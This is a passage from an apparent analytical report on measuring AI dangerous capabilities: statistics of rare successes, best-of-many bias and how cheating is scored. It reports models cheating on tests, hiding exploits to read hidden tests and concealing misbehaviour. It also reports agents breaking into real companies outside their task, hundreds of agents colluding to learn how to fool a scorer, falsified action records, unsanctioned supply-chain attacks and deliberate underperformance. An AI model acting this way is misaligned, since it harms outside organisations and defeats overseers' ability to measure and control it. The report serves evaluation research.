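ExploitGym, another test in Cheng and colleagues' report, has a check of this kind built in. It gives a model a known flaw in a piece of software and asks for an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack. A model succeeds only if it submits the right flag and a second model, acting as judge, finds that it used the intended flaw. Across 898 flaws, the results for two Anthropic models were:

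| Model | Flags captured by any route | Flags captured through the intended flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 |

Opus 4.6 captured more than half of its flags by an unintended route, compared with less than a third for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview did about six times as well as Opus 4.6 when every flag was counted, and about ten times as well when only flags captured through the intended flaw were counted. Including the unintended successes would therefore have made the older model look closer to the newer one than it was.

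However, the unintended routes still let the models run their own code on the target, which is what an attacker wants, whichever flaw makes it possible. The higher counts are the better measure of danger if the other flaws were in the software itself, and the lower counts are better if those flaws were in the test setup. Whether a success is spurious therefore depends on the threat model, as it did with memorised toxin recipes.

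Testers can also make spurious successes less likely. ExploitBench replays many of its exploits with the computer's memory arranged in different ways, so an exploit that relies on a memory address copied from one run will fail. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) relied mainly on flaws that nobody had reported, which the model could not have memorised, because it sometimes referred to published instructions for exploiting known flaws.

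### The best of twenty configurations

Elicitation creates another problem because testers try many configurations, meaning combinations of prompts, tools and settings, and keep the one that does best. Suppose they try 20 configurations, give each one 20 runs, and all of them truly succeed 5% of the time. A score of 15% or more requires at least three successes:

P(one configuration scores at least 15%) = 1 − Σ C(20, i)(0.05)^i(0.95)^(20−i), for i from 0 to 2, ≈ 7.5%

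P(at least one of the 20 does) ≈ 1 − (1 − 0.075)^20 ≈ 79%

On average, the best of the 20 will score about 16%, three times its true success rate. The testers have improved nothing but will probably believe they have found a much better prompt.

The difficulty remains when one configuration really is better. If its true rate is 15% and the other 19 stay at 5%, then on average about two configurations will score 15% or more, and the better one will be among them only 60% of the time. Retesting the top few is therefore safer than retesting only the winner.

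Running the winning configuration again on the same tasks would show whether it had been lucky, but not whether its prompt suits those tasks in particular. For example, a prompt that tells the agent to look first in a certain folder will keep working on the development tasks if their flags happen to be there. The retest therefore needs new tasks. A configuration with a true success rate of 5% has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring 15% or more in 100 runs on new tasks of similar difficulty.

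Testers can reasonably choose the best configuration, since an attacker would do the same, but it is a mistake to report the score that led them to choose it. Carlini and colleagues make a similar point about cost. The run in which Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The whole search of about a thousand runs cost nearly $20,000, though it also found several dozen other problems.

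A developer that wanted its model to look safe could instead report the configuration with the fewest successes. If all 20 configurations truly succeed 15% of the time, there is about a 55% chance that at least one will have no successes in 20 runs. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological hazards, notes that companies have tested several variants of a model on ordinary benchmarks to get a flattering score, and warns that something similar could happen with safety tests. It also criticises reports that give results only for models with safeguards switched on, since these results can make a model look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak.

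### Two exploits, then 181

A rare success that survives this scrutiny may matter mainly as a sign of future capability. In March 2026, Anthropic described an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to turn flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total. That is $2,000 per success, although with only two successes the 95% interval runs from about $550 to $16,500. Anthropic called the two successes "concerning" and predicted that models would soon be as good at writing exploits as they are at finding flaws.

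In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that they had repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits and made substantial progress towards another 29. Success rates also depend on the number of attempts, but Mythos Preview's rate was higher than Opus 4.6's unless it made at least about 90 times as many attempts. The testers had removed some of the browser's protections in both experiments, including the sandbox that limits the damage an exploit can do, so these exploits would not have worked by themselves against an ordinary user.

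The capability formula of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggests why a rare success might be an early warning. It can be rewritten as:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a(θ − b)

With a set to 1 and the task's difficulty b fixed, a model's capability θ has to rise by 4.6 units to take its success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and by another 4.6 units to take it to about 1 in 2. If capability grows steadily, then, a model that succeeds in 1% of runs is about halfway from succeeding in 1 in 10,000 runs to succeeding in half of them.

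The formula also shows that running a test 300 times per model instead of ten can more than double the warning it gives. With ten runs, testers have an even chance of seeing a success only once the true rate reaches 6.7%, compared with 0.23% for 300 runs. From that point, capability would have to grow by about 2.6 units before the model succeeded half the time with the ten-run test, and by about 6.1 units with the 300-run test.

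This only works if the success came from the capability in question. A model that guesses a four-digit PIN once in 10,000 tries will not guess any better after more training. Testers can look for signs that a rare success was more than luck, such as failed runs that get further than before, or a success rate that rises when they improve the agent.

Rare successes don't always precede reliable ones. On AISI's hardened network, described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, and the next models tested succeeded in every completed run. Cheng and colleagues report that on ExploitBench, Mythos Preview reached the highest level, running arbitrary code inside the browser's JavaScript engine, for 21 of 41 flaws. No other model reached that level with the standard software, though one did for two flaws with its own proprietary agent software. A tester who used only the standard software would have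 seen no sign that any other model could reach that level, so poor elicitation can hide an early warning as well as a present capability.

The Firefox case is also easier to read as a warning in hindsight, and nobody has counted the rare successes that weren't followed by stronger results. Anthropic's prediction may not have been independent evidence either, because Carlini and colleagues had been testing Mythos Preview for about a month by 7 April, and some staff may already have seen how well it was doing.

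Even a correct warning doesn't show what Opus 4.6 could do. METR's guidelines count improvements that someone could plausibly make to the same model, and Mythos Preview was a different model. If better prompts had raised Opus 4.6 from two exploits to 100, the first test would have underestimated it. Mythos Preview's result shows instead that Anthropic had little time to prepare safeguards for the next model.

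A rare success can also do harm without becoming more frequent. Once a model has written a working exploit, people can copy and reuse it without needing the model to write another, so the exploit's reliability matters more than the model's. In one ExploitBench task, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time.

### What the EU Code and developers' frameworks require

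The European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) gives the most detailed official requirements on elicitation. The Code is meant to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, but it is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. Its safety chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

Companies that sign the Code agree to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and minimise the risk of underestimating a model. They must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model and give it the kind of tools it will have in normal use. Their testers need enough time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks. Even without counting weekends, that is about twice the calendar time METR had with o1. Testers also need enough computing power to repeat runs and enough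 engineering support to fix bugs or refusals that artificially lower results.

That instruction on bugs concerns only errors that make a model look too weak. But the Code also requires internal validity, so results must be as accurate as possible and free of methodological flaws, whether these make a model look too weak or too strong. The European Commission's examples of ways to demonstrate validity are large samples, tests of statistical significance, repeated evaluations under different conditions, close inspection of what the model did, and measures to keep test questions out of training data. The appendix on model evaluations sets no minimum success rate and no rule for how to count a single success. Under the Code, companies define the criteria for acceptable risk in their own frameworks.

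Developers' frameworks often share the Code's concern about underestimating models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists full elicitation as a common feature of these policies. A later edition quotes some passages about frequency, though they concern safeguards. A version of Anthropic's policy, since rewritten, required that attackers be highly unlikely to "consistently" obtain seriously harmful information from a model. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, says that even a determined person should not be able to "reliably" obtain advice on weapons of mass destruction. Neither passage gives a number. Under its framework, Meta will pause development if a model "appears to uniquely enable" one of the framework's threat scenarios, which could presumably happen after a single success.

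METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) includes a specific success rate. The document is a template written for an imaginary developer and does not necessarily reflect METR's own views. One of its thresholds concerns models that can carry out damaging cyberattacks for no more than human experts would cost. A model reaches this threshold by solving, "with 50% reliability", hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours.

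A model can meet the threshold's definition but fail the test for it. Suppose an expert charges $100 an hour, and a model solves an eight-hour challenge in 2% of runs at $4 each. A success costs $200 with the model and $800 with the expert, so the model meets the cost-based definition but falls far short of the test's 50% reliability. If the testers run the model up to 35 times in a loop and count the whole loop as one attempt, its reliability rises to 51%. The Code mentions extra computation during a test as a legitimate form of elicitation, so a developer could defend either way of counting.

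Developers have already used measures that count one success in several attempts as a pass. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers' practices with the Code, notes that Anthropic reported pass@5 results in some of its weapons-related tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model with a 2% success rate has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs, so a pass@5 test would usually still miss the capability.

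McCaslin and colleagues' checklist would make a developer's own rule visible, though they don't propose one either. Developers following it would report the number of runs, the uncertainty in the results, and statistics such as the average and the highest score. They would also state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and whether they registered in advance what would prove their conclusions wrong. A developer that hadn't registered this could see one success in 200 runs and only then decide that one was too few.

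## GPT-5.6 Sol's three scores: successes obtained by cheating

A developer has to decide which successes count, as well as how many to require. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026 and caught the model cheating. For the same runs, METR reported a "time horizon" of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if the testers discarded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

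### From success rates to hours

A 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An 11-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works on them. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would.

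METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the testers arrive at the number. They pay skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and average the times of those who succeed. They then run the agent six times on each task. Finally, they fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, which can be written as:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

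Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the capability formula of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, with difficulty measured by the logarithm of t.

The curve smooths over large differences between tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

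METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol were:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The upper limit for the second, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR also considers its tasks too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably, and the second and third estimates, along with much of the first one's interval, are above that threshold.

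The rule for scoring cheating affects GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon far more than most other uncertainties in the method. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another. Counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as success instead of failure multiplies its horizon by about 24.

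That difference is 4.6 doublings. Leading models' horizons have recently doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so the scoring rule makes as much difference as a year and a half of progress. The scoring rule also changes the model's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that a score of 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

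### A few cheating runs on the longest tasks

To see why the horizon moves so far, suppose an agent solves 80% of one-hour tasks without cheating. On 16-hour tasks, it succeeds without cheating in 40% of runs, cheats in 20%, and fails in 40%. A curve through these two points gives a horizon of 8.5 hours if cheating counts as failure, 16 hours if the testers discard the cheating runs, and 50 hours if cheating counts as success.

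Now suppose the agent cheats in 30% of the 16-hour runs and fails in only 30%. If cheating counts as success, its horizon rises to about 1,250 hours. The agent appears to do almost as well on 16-hour tasks as on one-hour tasks, so the curve is nearly flat and falls to 50% only at task lengths far beyond any the agent attempted.

According to Transformer, METR's coding tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so a horizon of 270 hours depends on the curve keeping its shape well past the data. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked that shape using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that tasks barely get harder for AI as the time people need rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but that METR's assumption of a steady increase is close to right elsewhere. This supports the 11.3-hour estimate more than the 270-hour one, because none of these tasks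 can show whether the increase stays steady over several weeks of work.

### What METR caught, and what it may have missed

METR says a model cheats when it improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

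METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for cheating, and several people then review the suspicious runs. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of agent software. METR thinks prompts and the exact wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats.

The result of over 270 hours counts all cheating as success, whether or not anyone detects it. The other two results count a run as an honest success if nobody noticed the cheating, so a model could improve its score under METR's standard method by getting better at hiding its cheating. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to conceal misbehaviour.

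### What each rule assumes

Suppose testers want to know how often a model could solve a task honestly. Let s be the share of runs in which it does so, c the share in which it cheats, and q the chance that it would have solved the task in those cheating runs if no shortcut had been available. Then:

honest success rate = s + cq

Nobody observes q, but each scoring rule gives it a value:

- Counting cheating as failure sets q to 0.
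- Discarding the cheating runs sets q to s/(1 − c), the success rate in the remaining runs.
- Counting cheating as success sets q to 1.

Counting cheating as failure is the right rule for measuring what the model has shown it can do in the intended way. But it probably underestimates what the model could do, because a model that takes a shortcut might have succeeded without it. If METR caught most of the cheating, its figure of 11.3 hours is therefore closer to a cautious estimate of demonstrated skill than to an upper limit.

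Discarding runs with cheating gives an accurate success rate only if the model is equally likely to cheat in runs where it would have succeeded honestly and in runs where it would have failed. Suppose a model can honestly solve a task 30% of the time. In 100 runs, it tries honestly first, succeeds 30 times, and cheats in 50 of the 70 runs where it gets stuck. Discarding those 50 leaves 30 successes in 50 runs, or 60%, twice the true rate. Counting them as failures gives the correct 30%.

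A different model with the same skill might cheat from the start in 50 runs chosen at random. It would then solve 15 of the other 50. Discarding the cheating runs now gives the correct 30%, while counting them as failures gives 15%. The records can help testers choose between the rules, since a model that worked on the problem for hours before cheating was probably stuck.

Discarding the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated left METR with no data for several of its informative long tasks. Random cheating would rarely do this. If a model cheated in 30% of runs regardless of the task, it would cheat in all six runs of a task only about once in 1,400 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol must have cheated mainly on certain tasks, either because they were hard or because they had bugs that were easy to exploit. In both cases, its results on the remaining tasks are a poor guide to how it would have done on the missing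 ones.

METR could fix the bugs and run the tasks again to measure q rather than assume it. That would take time, and a capable model might find other bugs, so the measurement might cover only the tasks where the repair worked.

Counting cheating as success measures whether the model can get the result by any means. Even as a measure of that, 270 hours is misleading, because the human times come from people who were supposed to do the task properly. Suppose a person needs 20 hours to write a program but only 30 minutes to extract the expected answer from hidden source code. A model that extracts the answer has done a 30-minute task but gets credit for a 20-hour one. A time horizon that allows any means would also need human times for the shortcuts.

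As with the unintended flaws in ExploitGym, a shortcut matters only if it exists outside the test. A company that wants a faster training program gains nothing from a model that tampers with the program's timer. METR was partly assessing whether GPT-5.6 Sol could automate AI research, so its standard rule suits that question better than the rule that gives 270 hours.

METR instead based its conclusion about that threat on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on the model's scores on other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models in software and research tasks and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. If the model also cheated undetected on those benchmarks, its scores would be too high, which would strengthen the conclusion. But this evidence is less independent than METR's own tests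 would have been, because OpenAI chose what to share.

### A failed task that contains a working exploit

A run that METR scores as a failure at software engineering can still be evidence of another capability, such as hacking. To learn about hidden tests through a submission, GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had to work out that the scoring system would run its code, write code that collected the information, and find a way to get it back. Someone attacking an online service that runs its customers' programs would need similar skills.

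Harding and Sharadin's definition supports separating attempts at the assigned task from attempts to exploit the scorer. The model's output is best explained as directed at the scoring system, so it was an attempt of the second kind. Testers could check this by moving the hidden tests out of the model's reach and seeing whether its approach changes.

The harder an exploit is to carry out, the more hacking skill it shows. A model that opens an answer file left in its own folder has shown almost none, but one that had to break out of a restricted environment to reach the file has shown much more. Finding a way into the scoring system in 40 of 50 attempts would suggest a dependable skill, whereas 40 of 2,000 might mean that the model had happened to find a few careless mistakes. Reviewers who search only for successful cheating would miss the failed attempts needed to work out this success rate.

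Testers can follow up by asking the model to obtain the hidden tests in a sealed environment and measuring its success rate, as they would for any other hacking challenge. That would test the capability without relying on the model's willingness to cheat. The original runs remain evidence of propensity, because nobody had asked the model to attack anything. A model that is both able and inclined to hack without being asked can also harm outsiders, as OpenAI agents did when they broke into the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

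METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct, because OpenAI would then probably also have noticed more dangerous tendencies. METR added that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

Some later models cheat much less in tests. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports results from the security company Gray Swan, which measured how often models pursued a score instead of completing the task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan used its own 25 scenarios, so these rates can't be compared with METR's findings, but they suggest that the choice of scoring rule would hardly affect some models' results and could completely change those of others.

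### Answers stored in training

A model can also succeed in an unintended way without doing anything suspicious during the run. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, a model has to change the project's code to pass a set of tests. The problems and their solutions are public, so a model may have seen them in training.

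OpenAI, which had published the benchmark in August 2024, stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated. The company's audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions.

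Flawed tests make models look weaker than they are, while memorized solutions make them look stronger. At least 82 problems, about 16% of the benchmark, had flawed tests, so a model whose correct solutions all failed those tests could score at most about 84%. A model that had memorized the published solutions could score higher, because the tests were written with those solutions in mind. Near the top of the scale, a higher score might therefore reflect more memorization rather than better programming.

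METR's three rules are hard to apply here, because reviewers can't reliably pick out the runs in which a model used a stored answer. A remembered solution may look exactly like one the model has just worked out. Testers can instead compare old problems with new ones. Suppose a model solves 80% of the old problems and 60% of equally difficult new ones, and always solves a problem whose answer it has stored. It must then have stored the answers to half of the old problems:

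0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8

The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the new problems match the old ones in difficulty. If the new problems are harder, failures caused by the added difficulty will be counted as failures caused by a lack of memorized answers.

Harding and Sharadin treat success by memorisation as a coincidence, and for this benchmark that seems right under almost any threat model. A memorised repair is of little use because the project already has it, whereas a memorised recipe for a toxin can still harm people. The benchmark is supposed to predict whether a model can solve problems that nobody has solved yet. OpenAI says tracking this skill is an important part of its framework for dangerous capabilities, so an inflated score could lead it to the wrong decision about safeguards.

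Replacing the benchmark has helped only temporarily. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro in a similar way. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the older benchmark "Flawed".

### Longer tasks and human judges

METR published new capability measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports that the update adds tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones, as well as more open-ended work.

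GPT-5.6 Sol's higher estimates were so uncertain partly because they required extending the curve beyond the data. Longer tasks reduce that need, but they don't prevent cheating. They are also expensive to build and to time with human experts, so a test will probably contain few of them, and a bug in one could still change a model's estimated horizon substantially.

Some of the open-ended tasks aren't scored automatically. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers judged the results, so the models had no hidden test suite to attack. The researchers found none of the designs useful. A model could still try to impress human judges with work that only looks good, and people take much longer than a program to score a thousand runs.

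## Break-ins during tests in 2026: what intention adds to the judgement

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated within METR's tests. In other tests in 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of real organisations without being asked. Some seem to have mistaken a real company for part of the exercise, while others knew that the company was real and outside their task. It is natural to judge these cases differently, but it is less obvious whether the difference matters when assessing what the models can do.

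### Three real companies in a simulated exercise

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins by three of the company's models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found six in which the model had broken into a real organisation. In all six, the model was working on a hacking challenge from Irregular. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

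In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. It had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real one, and got into a database of production data. In each run, it eventually described the target as real in its written reasoning but didn't stop. In two of them, it continued after concluding that the real company must be part of the exercise.

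In another run, Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry. The software stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company that routinely installs new software to check it, and the model got further into that company's systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the software would be unacceptable if the internet were real. It then decided that it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

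In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it later worked out that the target was unrelated to the challenge.

Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models had pursued a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. Anthropic was judging its own products, and was arranging for METR to review the evidence independently. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but this isn't the rate at which the models mistake real companies for simulated ones, because they may never have come across a real company in most of the other runs.

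### Clues about a scorer that wasn't there

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July knew that it was a real company. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, the hacking test described earlier, and were told to use only one intended flaw in each target program. This is impossible for an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

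By then the agents had worked out how to produce the right flags. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. They hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how that scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had. So these agents, too, acted on a false belief, but it was about the test rather than the company they attacked.

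Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other runs, and 21 in helping the other agents. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60%. The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced the labels, had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing.

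Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope, and the investigators found none that considered it an intended part of the task. One agent refused to take part because the activity was malicious, but most of those that expressed doubts carried on.

### Sawing a plank, and sawing Smith's plank

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man who knows that he is sawing a plank but not that the plank belongs to Smith. His one act can be described as sawing a plank or as sawing Smith's plank, and it is intentional only under the first description. Anscombe's test is whether we can ask him "Why are you doing that?" and expect a reason. If he can truthfully answer "I didn't know I was doing that", the act wasn't intentional under the description we used.

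Donald Davidson applied the same idea to Hamlet, who stabs the man hiding behind a curtain without knowing that it is Polonius. Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the curtain but doesn't intentionally kill Polonius. Davidson held that an act is still something a person did, not just something that happened to him, if it was intentional under at least one description.

If we take the models' written reasoning at face value, Opus 4.7 at first intentionally attacked "the target of the exercise" but did not intentionally attack "a real company". Once it recognised the company as real and continued, the most that could be said in its defence, in two runs, was that it did not intentionally attack "a company outside the exercise". Mythos 5 intentionally published malicious software, but it didn't intentionally break into the security company, at least at the start, because it didn't know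 that the company existed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no such excuse, because they knew whose systems they were attacking and knew that their instructions didn't cover those systems.

The agents may still not have wanted to harm Hugging Face. Philosophers disagree about whether someone intentionally causes a harm that they foresee but don't aim at. Asking what the agents were aiming at is probably more useful to evaluators, because the aim helps predict what the agents would do next.

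### What an intention could be in a model

All of this assumes that a model can have intentions. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a permissive account of intention, which he called the intentional stance. We take this stance when we predict a chess program's next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. For Dennett, if such predictions work reliably, there is no further fact about whether the program really has beliefs and desires.

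The Hugging Face attack gives this approach some support. If the agents wanted to learn about the scorer, we would expect them to lose interest once they searched and found nothing. One agent had coordinated much of the earlier work on fooling the scorer but was not a main coordinator of the attack. It assigned others to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the test's target programs, and it seemed to lose interest in the attack when they found none.

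Several combinations of beliefs and desires usually fit the same behaviour, which makes intention hard to infer. When Opus 4.7 continued its attack, it may have believed the real company was a permitted target, or it may have been disposed to continue whatever it believed. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) draws a warning from the attempts to teach sign language to apes in the 1960s and 1970s. Researchers interpreted the signs of a chimpanzee called Nim as sentences, until one of them, Herb Terrace, reviewed the recordings and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without noticing. Nim may simply have learned that making a lot of signs brought food and tickles.

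A stricter approach asks whether an agent would still have acted if the outcome had not depended on it. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a formal definition along these lines in 2018. In simplified form, an agent does *a* in order to bring about an outcome O if there is some alternative *b* such that:

EU(a) > EU(b), but EU(b, with O supplied anyway) ≥ EU(a)

An option's expected utility (EU) is the average value of its possible results by the agent's own standards. Suppose an agent values passing its test at 100 points and subtracts 5 for the effort of an attack. Its chance of passing is 10% without information about the scorer and 40% with it. If an attack is sure to yield the information, attacking has an EU of 35 and not attacking has an EU of 10. If the agent were given the information, not attacking would have an EU of 40, so it would have no reason to attack. Getting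 the information was therefore its aim. If the damage to the company were going to happen anyway, not attacking would still have an EU of only 10, so the agent would still attack, which shows that the damage wasn't an aim.

Nobody has a list of a model's values, so testers must approximate the definition by experiment. They could rerun the test with the scorer's code supplied and count how many agents still attack. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, recommend such comparisons and give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, the whining is probably a learned habit and not an attempt to mislead.

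Such experiments can also give the wrong answer. An agent with two aims may carry on after testers satisfy one of them, and most of the 100 attackers showed an interest in both the scorer and the solutions. Changing the prompt may also change what a model believes about its situation. Smith and colleagues found that some prompts that seem to make a model lie may instead change its beliefs.

Investigators know about the models' aims in these incidents mostly from the models' written reasoning, which can leave out what influenced a model. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave models a hint about the right answer to a question. The hint often changed a model's answer, but the reasoning mentioned it in only 20% to 30% of those cases.

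There is some reason to trust the agents' reasoning in the Hugging Face case. They falsified actions in about 7% of the records but showed no sign of trying to falsify their reasoning. It may be harder to infer later models' intentions from their reasoning. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra better than its predecessor at controlling what appears in its reasoning.

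Researchers also look for intentions in a model's internal states, the numbers its network computes as it works. To check whether a deception detector works, they need clear examples of deceptive and honest behaviour, and Smith and colleagues argue that these are missing. They give the example of a model trained to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded bias against some nationalities but penalised any mention of nationality, so it learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. The model might have planned to hide its bias or picked up a habit of wording, and a researcher who doesn't know which can't say whether a detector should flag its summaries as deceptive.

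### Unrequested attacks in simulation

Intention is most clearly relevant to judging a model's propensity. A single incident is weak evidence of propensity, so AISI recreated the circumstances many times. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which models received an ordinary hacking challenge and other language models simulated everything around them, so that nothing could reach a real system. Supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that other people rely on, were outside the scope of the challenge.

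GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block this behaviour.

These figures combine how often a model starts an attack with how often it completes one it has started, which Harding and Sharadin's definition of capability treats separately. If both models had started an attack in 35% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's 29.2% would mean it completed 83% of its attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 6.3% would mean it completed 18%. The gap would then reflect skill, not willingness. The rates are also weak evidence of skill, because a language model presumably decided how the simulated developers responded, and a real developer might be harder to fool.

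AISI's other results give more evidence about what GPT-6 Astra was aiming at. The model may have misunderstood which targets the original instructions allowed, but that can't explain every attack. Help Net Security reports that AISI also tried stricter instructions, which allowed attacks only on certain named local systems. The model still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

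GPT-6 Astra also often asked for permission, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply with the instruction to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This makes the higher rate harder to interpret, because a model that asks may stop when someone says no. Sending a clear refusal in half of the runs would show whether GPT-6 Astra stops.

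AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation. If a model suspects that the developers aren't real, it may intend its attack only as a move in a game, as Mythos 5 may have done. But Mythos 5 was wrong to suspect this, so such a suspicion doesn't make a model safe to connect to the internet.

OpenAI's own results seem to suggest the opposite. OpenAI reports that on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol and was better at staying within its authorised scope. Both findings can be true, because a model may respect limits in ordinary programming and ignore them when it is stuck on a hacking challenge. A propensity measured in one setting is therefore a poor guide to behaviour in another. OpenAI acknowledges that a model's awareness of being tested also limits these results.

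### When a model fails on purpose

Intention also affects what failures show. A model that recognises a test may have a reason to do badly. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. In one study that Summerfield and colleagues describe, a model had the goal of advancing mathematical research, and researchers told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of the answers right. It did worse than without this warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

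Earlier, we saw that n failed runs put a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on a model's success rate. That calculation assumes that the model tries every time. If it really tries in only a share t of the runs, and would succeed with probability p when it does, the bound becomes:

p ≤ 3/(tn)

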